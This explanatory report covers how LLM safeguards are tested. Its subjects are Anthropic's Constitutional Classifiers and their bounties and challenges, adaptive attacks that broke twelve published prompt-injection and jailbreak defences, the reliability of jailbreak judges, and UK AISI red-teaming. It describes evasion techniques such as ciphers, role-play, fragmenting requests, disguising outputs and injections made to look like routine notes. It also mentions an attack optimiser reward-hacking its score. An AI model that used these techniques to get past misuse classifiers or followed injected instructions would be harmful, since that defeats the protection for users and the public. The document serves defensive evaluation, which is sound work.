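Redwood blamed its injury classifier's weakness partly on a small model and a shortage of adversarial examples. Anthropic avoided both limits with Constitutional Classifiers, two misuse classifiers built from versions of its model Claude and trained largely on examples that a language model wrote. Anthropic tested them in three ways. In a bounty for invited attackers, nobody found a universal jailbreak. In an automated test, the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In a week-long public challenge in February 2025, one team found a universal jailbreak.

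### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to block and what to allow. The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. It allows household chemistry, cooking and school lessons. It also allows content about other crimes, such as counterfeiting, because this classifier is meant to block only chemical weapons content.

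A language model trained to help with any request, even harmful ones, then writes questions for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers multiply these examples by translating and rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. For the prototype, they also had a model invent new attacks. Including examples of allowed content improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, probably because the classifiers learned more exactly where the boundary lay. When a new danger appears, the developers can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

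The output classifier reads only the answer, and after every token it estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. Because it doesn't see the prompt, an attacker could evade it by asking for an answer in a code that makes sense only alongside the prompt. Anthropic therefore trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up such a code, whatever the subject.

Scoring an unfinished answer also affects how the output classifier has to learn. Its prediction during training is a mixture of two quantities:

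p(t) = (1 − ω) · s(t) + ω · max{ s(τ) : τ ≤ t }

Here s(t) is the score after token t, and the maximum is the highest score so far. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training, after which only the highest score counts. This matches how the system works, since it cannot resume an answer it has stopped. If the scores for a harmless answer are 10%, 80% and 30%, the running maximum is 10%, 80% and 80%, so training penalises the false alarm at every later token too. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token receives a correction.

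An output classifier can also stop a harmful answer too late. Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts and found 117 in which the model gave harmful information before the classifier stopped it.

### The prototype bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report security flaws. Anthropic announced one for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, and ran it through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, including academics and experienced red-teamers, and 183 became active. Participants had black-box access for two months to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers, and Anthropic told them how the system was built.

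Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To grade the replies, Anthropic had a model without safeguards answer each question and turned its answers into a checklist of key points. A reply succeeded if it scored at least half as high as the average unguarded answer. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got answered. For most of the programme, they could resubmit a report once after learning which replies had passed.

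Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's figure of over 3,000 hours comes from the lower end of that interval. The researchers calibrated the estimate against the hours participants reported, which may have been too high.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered at least seven. Under a stricter rule requiring as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

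The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Few people would use a chatbot that refused almost half of their requests, so the bounty tested a system that Anthropic could not have deployed.

The most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading checklist. Some participants asked about a harmless process that shared vocabulary with the dangerous one, while others obtained very long answers that happened to cover many of the listed points. Sharma and colleagues judged many of these answers much less useful than their scores suggested. One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but it worked because of a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response. The bug was in the software around the classifier, but an attacker could still have exploited it.

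The choice of questions mattered as well. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest.

Sharma and colleagues used the best participant's six answers out of ten to illustrate why partial success might not be enough for an attacker. Suppose that making a weapon takes 50 steps and every one must succeed. A novice with fully detailed instructions completes each step with probability 95%, and one with half the detail completes it with probability 50%. If the guarded model gives full detail for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest, the average chance per step is

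0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, to 0.77⁵⁰, or about 0.0002%. This is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which would restore full detail at every step. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative. Its main weakness is that it allows the novice only one attempt at each step, when a real person could notice a failed step and ask again.

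### Ten thousand synthetic attacks

For the automated test, Anthropic built a version of the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and limited it to chemical weapons. The researchers generated prompts for ten questions by combining published jailbreaks, techniques from internal red-teaming, and transformations such as translation and ciphers. They discarded prompts that did not get a harmful answer even from a model without safeguards.

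According to Anthropic's summary of the research, 86% of the 10,000 prompts succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the classifiers. The bar for success was lower than in the bounty. To count as a success, an answer had to cover a quarter of the topics in an unguarded answer, including at least two harmful ones, and a language model had to confirm that the answer addressed the original question.

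The new classifiers refused far fewer harmless requests than the prototype. On 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more in chemistry, where the classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of ordinary conversations and 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

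Anthropic took more care over this static test than most developers do. A held-out set of 5,681 prompts used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, and some of its attacks were designed to get past classifiers. But the researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset within set limits on false positives, which probably inflated the result a little.

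The larger limitation is that the researchers didn't revise prompts that failed. If an attacker drew prompts at random from a similar collection, and each independently had a 4.4% chance of getting a harmful answer, 16 tries would give an even chance of at least one success. No single transformation got harmful answers to all ten questions, so the test found no universal jailbreak, but it could only have found one that the researchers had already included in the collection.

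Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the bounty's prompts. These succeeded 16% of the time against a model without safety training, 14% against ordinary Claude, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even the model without safety training rarely gave a useful answer, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to disguise them. The prompts succeeded even less often against an improved version of the classifiers, which refused about 1.74% of traffic. But participants had written the prompts to beat the prototype, so this was another static test for the improved version.

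### The public challenge

On February 3, 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by Constitutional Classifiers online and invited anyone to try to get past the classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader decided whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. Two days later Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

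Nearly 14,000 people tried the system, but only 339 passed the first level. Anthropic counts these 339 as its participants and estimates that they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four teams did on the sixth and seventh. One team, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, used what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. Another winner's method was a borderline case, because the winner had to change it substantially for some questions and supply parts of the answer in advance for the last one. The other two winners used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000.

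The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for suspicious words. None of these ideas was new, and the synthetic attacks had included ciphers too, but people who could see which attempts failed found versions that worked.

The automatic grader's mistakes were too few to matter much. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of all submissions.

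### Why the results differ

| | Prototype bounty | Synthetic test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active, by invitation | None after the prompts were written | 339 who passed at least one level |
| Effort | About 4,720 hours over two months | 10,000 prompts | About 3,700 hours in a week |
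| Feedback | Grades on a report, usually with one resubmission | None | A grade for any answer submitted |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 points more than Claude alone | No figure in Anthropic's results |
| Success in the headline result | All ten questions, at half the unguarded detail | One harmful answer | All eight questions |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | 4.4% of attacks succeeded | One universal jailbreak and one borderline case |

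The 4.4% has little bearing on the other two results because it is a rate per prompt, while they concern whether anyone found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for every question. A classifier could block 99.9% of a collection of attacks and still have a universal jailbreak, or let through many isolated answers without having one.

The bounty and the challenge are easier to compare, and their results conflict less than they seem to. At a steady rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, as in the challenge, attackers would have a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. Luck alone could explain the difference, even if the two systems were equally strong.

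They probably were not equally strong. A classifier that refuses 44% of all traffic is much harder to get past than one that people could use every day. The challenge's participants also had the advantage of feedback, since they could try a variation, have it graded and adjust it as often as they liked. Anthropic points out that real attackers would have no such grader and could check an answer only by trying to follow it. Participants also had a fixed target, whereas on a live service Anthropic could update the classifiers when it found a weakness. But a real attacker would have more than a week.

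The challenge was also open to everyone. Since one success is enough, the outcome depends on the most skilled attacker, and 14,000 people are more likely to include an exceptional one than 183 are. The prizes may have attracted such people. In the bounty, participants earned the full reward for an answer with half the detail, so they had little reason to look for a better one.

The claim that no universal jailbreak was found depends on how many questions an attack must get answered to count as universal. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority of questions in a domain, but their headline result counted only attacks that got answers to all ten. Anthropic's later tests also counted partial successes, and classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of eight questions. The nine reports with answers to seven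 or more of the ten questions came close to that standard, although some had exploited the checklist.

### The next generation

Cunningham and colleagues reported in January 2026 that attackers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 further attempts on classifiers of the original design. Four of these worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. Some attackers scattered pieces of a request through harmless text. Others had the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier did not recognise it.

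Anthropic responded to both weaknesses with the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together but cost 50% more to run. Anthropic then reduced the cost with a two-stage design, in which a small classifier, later replaced by a linear probe, did the initial screening.

| System | Compute, relative to the original design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
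|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The probe is cheap because it reuses calculations that Claude makes anyway, but training it raises a labelling problem. Each label covers a whole exchange, so the harmless opening of a harmful answer is labelled harmful. If two answers begin identically and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training pushes the probe's score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot raise an alarm, and weight the error at each token t by

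wₜ = e^(zₜ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

where zₜ is the averaged score and the sum runs over all the tokens scored in the exchange. If an exchange had only two scored tokens, with scores of −2 and 3, they would get 0.7% and 99.3% of the weight. The probe can therefore rate a harmless opening as harmless at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer costs it a lot.

For exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious, the system combines the probe's score (weighted 55%) with the larger classifier's score (weighted 45%). The two tend to make different mistakes, so each can catch some of what the other misses.

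Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the unguarded detail. This is the best record of the four systems, but the counts are small. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions about a third of the time. The test conditions also changed. The classifiers guarded different Claude models. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants the old questions with their checklists for practice.

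The saving in compute is much clearer. Anthropic says the final system uses about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but that compares a rate from the 2025 paper with one from a later trial on live traffic. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the original design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop was closer to a third. The final system refused slightly more than either of the two designs immediately before it.

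Anthropic has since added other layers, including a classifier for Claude Fable 5 that blocks one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Since June 2026 the company has also had Claude assess its own conversations, a method described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each answer, the system prompts Claude to judge whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

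On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated high priority, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so misuse that both miss does not lower them. Zhang and colleagues also report that, in real use, self-assessment uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Self-assessment runs after Claude has answered, so it can help Anthropic find attackers but cannot block the answer it assesses.

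### Continuing bounties

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues argue in *STACK* (2026) that time-limited red-teaming can make a system look much more secure than it is. Anthropic's own record supports this. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without finding a jailbreak that got detailed answers to every question. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks, although Cunningham and colleagues write that this took substantial effort and automated tools. They do not say which group succeeded, but the outside testers they thank include the UK government's AI Security Institute.

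Anthropic has kept the bounties going instead of relying on one result. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated, unreleased classifiers. When that programme ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a new one on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* currently lets accepted participants submit reports at any time and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Participants get free access to the company's most advanced model, with the same classifiers that protect it in public use.

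A permanent bounty can catch techniques that did not exist when a classifier launched, and it gives people who find a jailbreak a reason to report it. A lack of reports is harder to interpret, because the classifier may be strong or skilled people may have found better-paid work. The hours and attempts that Anthropic published for its earlier tests are therefore as important as the number of jailbreaks. The programme also pays only for universal jailbreaks, so it provides little evidence about narrow ones.

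Outsiders cannot easily check the results either. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to publish a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. They cannot reveal the test questions or details of the classifiers. These terms keep criminals from learning attacks that work, but they also leave Anthropic to judge its own safeguards.

Automated attackers may soon be better than human ones at this testing. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reports meeting that goal in October, after comparing an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Redwood had wanted many more rounds of attack and retraining than its contractors could supply, and an automated attacker could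 make those rounds practical.

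## Twelve published language-model defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group of fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and other organisations, published attacks on twelve existing defences for language models. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The new attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against nine of the defences, and 71–89% of the time against the other three. In April of that year, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had already reported getting past eight defences more than half the time, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*.

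### Four kinds of defence

Two of the twelve defences mainly target jailbreaks. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in data that the model reads for the user. For example, a user might ask an AI agent, a model that can operate tools such as email, to list the people invited to a meeting. An attacker could have hidden an instruction in the calendar entry for the agent to send that list to a stranger.

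Prompting defences change the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks untrusted data so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that data. RPO, one of the two jailbreak defences, adds text optimised to make the model refuse harmful requests.

Training defences use examples of attacks to teach the model itself to resist them. StruQ and MetaSecAlign do this for prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers does it for jailbreaks.

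Filters, like misuse classifiers, are detectors that run separately from the model. Three of the four filters (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard) are small text classifiers that their developers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary.

Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted data, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign that the model followed an instruction in the data. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, an instruction in the data probably caused it.

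### Four kinds of attacker

Every attack in the study repeatedly generates inputs, scores the results, and uses the most promising inputs to generate better ones. The attacks differ mainly in how they generate new inputs.

A gradient attack uses the model's internals to estimate which wording changes would help the attack succeed. Nasr and colleagues consider the method unreliable for text and used it only on RPO.

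In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model generates the proposals, and the researchers train it during the attack. It gets 32 sessions per target, with five tries in each, and receives the defended system's reply and a score after every try. Training then makes high-scoring proposals more likely. The researchers also give the model the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.

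In the search attack, a language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, a second model rates the results from 1 to 10, and a program keeps a varied pool of the best. Each search could send up to 800 queries to the defended system.

The last kind of attacker was human. Nasr and colleagues ran a public contest, which covered only prompt injection.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work instead of running every attack, so a different choice might have done even better.

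### Results for the twelve

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent reads messages and files that may contain injections. For those eight, the table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack with the new search. The agent was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the test of MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. For the other four defences, the third column gives results from the weaker attacks in the original evaluations.

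| Defence | Kind | Fixed or weak attack succeeds | Adaptive automated attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | 0% | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 62% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
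| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | 0% | 80% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% |

The benchmarks and measures vary, so the table cannot rank the defences. Data Sentinel's 80%, for example, is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task. *SecAlign* (2024) had already put StruQ's failure rate above 50% under an attack that optimises the injection. For Model Armor, the study's detailed results give 28% under the fixed attack, but its summary chart shows 0%, according to Willison's bar-by-bar description in *New prompt injection papers* (2025).

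The prompting defences gave almost no protection. The search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 100% of the time with no defence and 99% of the time with Spotlighting. The training defences relied on a fixed collection of attacks, an approach that had already given little protection in image research. The image networks that resisted attacks had been trained on new ones throughout training.

Keeping MELON's design secret gave it limited protection. On the open model Llama-3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time once the researchers supplied the paper and the implementation.

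Stopping the attack early could also have led to the wrong conclusion. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attack scored badly for much of its training, then improved abruptly after a few proposals partly worked. A tester with a smaller budget might have reported that the defence had survived an adaptive attack.

### The four detectors

Of the twelve defences, the filters are the most similar to misuse classifiers. The attacker had black-box access to them, but after each attempt the search received the detector's confidence score as well as its decision. An ordinary user would not see that score.

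| Filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 22 | 59% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that its resistance would survive tuning to an acceptable false positive rate. PromptGuard barely interfered with ordinary work but did little to stop attackers.

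Attacks were harder when the model behind the filter was OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The search succeeded 75% of the time with no filter, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. PromptGuard made no difference. The rate was 81% with Protect AI, but each figure comes from about 80 test cases, so the six-point rise could easily be chance.

The search had to find text that would both get past the filter and make the agent follow it, just as the 2017 attacks on image detectors had to defeat two systems at once. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes. Such a note contains nothing harmful in itself, and whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted. A filter strict enough to catch it would also block a lot of genuine correspondence. Combining several filters did not solve the problem either.

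### People against automated search

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Participants typed an injection into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and actions. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was in place. Shorter successful attacks earned more points.

Participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, 69 on MELON and hundreds on the detectors. Nasr and colleagues report that people beat every challenge, but the contest's detailed results seem to conflict with this, since they list a success rate of 0.0% for GPT-5 with Protect AI's detector. The discrepancy may be due to rounding or to the contest's stricter rule, which also required the agent to complete the user's original task.

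The contest and the automated search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. In every scenario at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%).

This comparison favours the human participants, because hundreds of them often attacked the same scenario, while the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. One run of the search was therefore about as good as a strong individual. Its results also varied a lot between runs, which suggests that several runs would have narrowed the gap with the participants as a group.

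The success rate per submission is a poor measure of how well a defence works. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place and 9.3% without it. It is more likely that people who had found a working attack kept submitting shorter versions of it to earn more points than that the filter helped attackers.

The human advantage may not have lasted, since Anthropic's automated red-teaming at least matched its bounty participants a year later.

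### Why fixed attack sets mislead

Developers often train a defence on published attacks and then test it on similar ones. Good results may then show only that the defence has learned what published attacks look like.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much worse classifiers perform on datasets they weren't trained on. He trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations, much like Anthropic's linear probe, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text. In the usual test, which holds back some prompts from each dataset, the classifier for the open model Llama-3.1-8B had an area under the ROC curve of 0.996. When Fomin instead held back a whole dataset at a time, it fell to 0.912.

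If the scores for attacks and for harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, that drop would reduce the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate from about 92% to 34%.

The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets. After merging two datasets, Fomin used 17 in this test, of which six contained only attacks and five only harmless text. A classifier can do well on such data by learning, for example, that anything formatted like an email from the energy company Enron is harmless. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Standard methods for making classifiers generalise better did not close the gap.

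Fomin's experiment used held-back prompts that were unfamiliar to the classifiers, but nobody was trying to get past the classifiers. A real attacker looks for inputs unlike the training data and keeps the ones that work.

An old attack may also fail because the model has learned to resist it, regardless of the defence. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the adaptive search beat the same model in three cases out of four.

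Developers who adapt attacks to their own defences can still choose a poor objective, as happened with image defences. JBShield checks a model's activations for two signals, one of toxic content and one of a jailbreak, and raises an alarm only if both are strong. Its developers reported that no attack succeeded on the open model Llama-3-8B, even one they had modified to target those signals. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) attacked the same model with full access and a better objective, and got past the detector 46% of the time on average.

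Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement and attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. This is a better test than most new defences get, but the inventors ran it themselves, and outside attackers have often been much more successful than a defence's inventors.

### The first try and the fifteenth

An adaptive attacker gets more tries and learns from each one. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured these two advantages separately. Their benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has one language model attack another in 21 tasks, such as protecting a password or judging a research paper. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees its earlier attempts and the replies to them. The defending model starts each round as a new chat, with no record of earlier rounds.

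Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender across 945 contests. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, the rates had reached 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and they were still rising when the contests ended.

Jain and colleagues tested whether repetition alone could explain much of Gemini's increase, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each will succeed at least once 14% of the time. On three of the tasks, they ran attackers with and without a memory of earlier rounds, giving both 15 tries. Attackers with a memory won 13 of 36 contests, while those without one won none of 36. The sample is small, but chance would very rarely produce a difference that large, so attackers needed to learn from earlier rounds to succeed on these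 tasks.

Memory helped the defending model too. In another experiment on three tasks, attackers won 57% of contests when the defender started afresh each round and 31% when it could see the earlier rounds. Memory should also help a misuse classifier that reads the whole conversation, although an attacker can remove that advantage by starting a new conversation.

Jain and colleagues also recorded 62 successful attack sequences and replayed them without changes. The sequences worked 67% of the time against the model they had originally worked against, but 12% against the other two. A system can therefore look much stronger than it is when it is tested with attacks recorded against a different system.

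Averages can also hide a serious weakness. In a larger follow-up on two tasks, Opus gave away a secret in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3, while Gemini accepted a forged claim of authority in 26 of 60 and Opus in none. A misuse classifier with a low overall attack success rate could similarly have one topic on which attacks often succeed.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

An adaptive attack needs a score to improve on, and it will exploit any flaw in that score. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, the goal was to make the model output a certain phrase. The attacker found that repeating a string many times earned a high score, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The score rose without revealing anything about the defence. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to rule it out.

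Prompt injection is relatively easy to grade, because a program can check whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file. But the program sometimes made mistakes, and human judges had to settle appeals in the contest. Jailbreaks are harder to grade. Researchers usually have another language model grade them, and an attack may fool that model too. For the two jailbreak defences, the attack's score included the verdict of a standard automatic judge, so exploiting that judge's mistakes could also raise the score.

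*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels. In one dataset of 330 replies in which a model had not refused, people labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. Mu's percentages imply that JailbreakBench's judge, which gives one overall verdict, counted about 85 successes, of which 30 were wrong. JADES, which splits the harmful question into parts and scores each one, counted about 77, of which 10 were wrong.

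The two totals are close to the human count because the judges' errors partly cancelled out. These errors would not cancel out against a strong defence. If every reply were useless, JailbreakBench's judge would still label about 12% of them successful, and JADES would label about 4%.

Repeated tries make this worse. Suppose an attacker gets ten useless replies and the judge's errors are independent. The judge with the 12% error rate would have about a 70% chance of wrongly reporting at least one success, and the judge with the 4% rate about a one-in-three chance. An adaptive test that relies on an unchecked judge can therefore make a defence look weaker than it is.

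The conclusion can depend on the choice of judge, as Nguyen and colleagues found with translation attacks. JADES was the most accurate judge on both of Mu's datasets, but its developers had created one of them and may have built the same idea of success into the judge and the dataset.

### What an imperfect filter is worth

The results for the four detectors may not carry over to misuse classifiers, because Nasr and colleagues tested the detectors only against prompt injection. An output classifier has an easier task, because it can check the answer for dangerous content, while an injected instruction can be ordinary. The study's two jailbreak defences were an added prompt and a retrained model, so it did not test a misuse classifier of the kind Anthropic uses.

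The twelve do not include prompt-injection defences in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted data. Nasr and colleagues left these out because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. These designs work only for a limited range of tasks, but within that range they do not depend on recognising an attack.

The test conditions also favoured the attackers, who saw confidence scores that a company would normally keep private and did not have their accounts suspended. They had a budget of 800 queries, but the median successful search on Gemini 2.5 Pro needed only 21 to 46, depending on the filter, which a person could send in an afternoon. The contest's participants, who had less information, also got past the detectors.

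A stronger objection is that the tests didn't include account suspensions. If a company suspended users after ten blocked attempts, an attacker might need several accounts to complete one search. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether each defence could be beaten, not how hard that was. Their success rates therefore don't measure the cost of an attack, which the AI Security Leaderboard later expressed in dollars.

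Nasr and colleagues reject the detectors as a complete defence but accept that filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers. Their measurements only partly support this. AgentDojo's fixed attack, a good stand-in for someone who copies a known method, succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 30% of the time with no filter, 28% with Model Armor, 26% with PromptGuard, 15% with Protect AI and 0% with PIGuard. Against Llama-3.3 70B, it succeeded 35% of the time both with PromptGuard and with no filter. Of the four filters, only PIGuard reliably stopped the copied attack, and it also stopped much of the agent's ordinary work.

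A better filter could still be useful without being robust. Suppose that 95 of 100 attackers copy published methods and five adapt their own. A filter that stopped all the copiers and none of the others would cut the number of successful attackers from 100 to five. That would be a great improvement if each success meant a spam message, but a much smaller one if a single success could help someone make a biological weapon.

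Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, argues that in security "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will find whatever gap remains. He recommends designing agents on the assumption that some injections will succeed. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, turns this advice into a rule that limits unsupervised agents, until filters are reliable, to at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted data, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world.

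Developers can limit the damage from an injected instruction by restricting an agent's permissions. They have no equally simple way to limit the damage from misuse, because the harmful answer is what the attacker wants. They can send risky requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, but they first have to recognise which requests are risky. A misuse classifier therefore has to be more reliable than a filter on an agent with few permissions. However, it gets more chances to catch an attacker, since someone trying to build a weapon probably needs useful answers to many questions, while one injected instruction may be enough to steal a file.

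## UK government testing of deployed safeguards

Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke came from research papers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, attacks the safeguards that companies put on their most capable models, often with the companies' help. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. Finding one took about 10 minutes for one leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

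### How a test runs

AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks that reliably get forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. They report their findings privately to the developer, who repairs the weakness, and then the testers try again.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, from May to August 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, and versions of its models with some of the guardrails removed. They could also read the reasoning that OpenAI's monitoring model wrote before each verdict. OpenAI exempted the testers from account bans and switched off individual safeguards so that they could probe the others separately.

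The two teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to correct how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain its classifiers. OpenAI also used the universal jailbreaks AISI had found to measure whether its monitoring improved.

Some of the weaknesses were in the product's configuration, which let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Retraining a classifier cannot fix these faults, because the classifier never processes the text. Like the software bug in Anthropic's prototype bounty, they are a reason to test the complete product as well as the classifier.

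Davies (2025) describes the same cycle with Anthropic in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of AISI's safeguards team. The team found attacks on Constitutional Classifiers, reported them and worked with the company on fixes.

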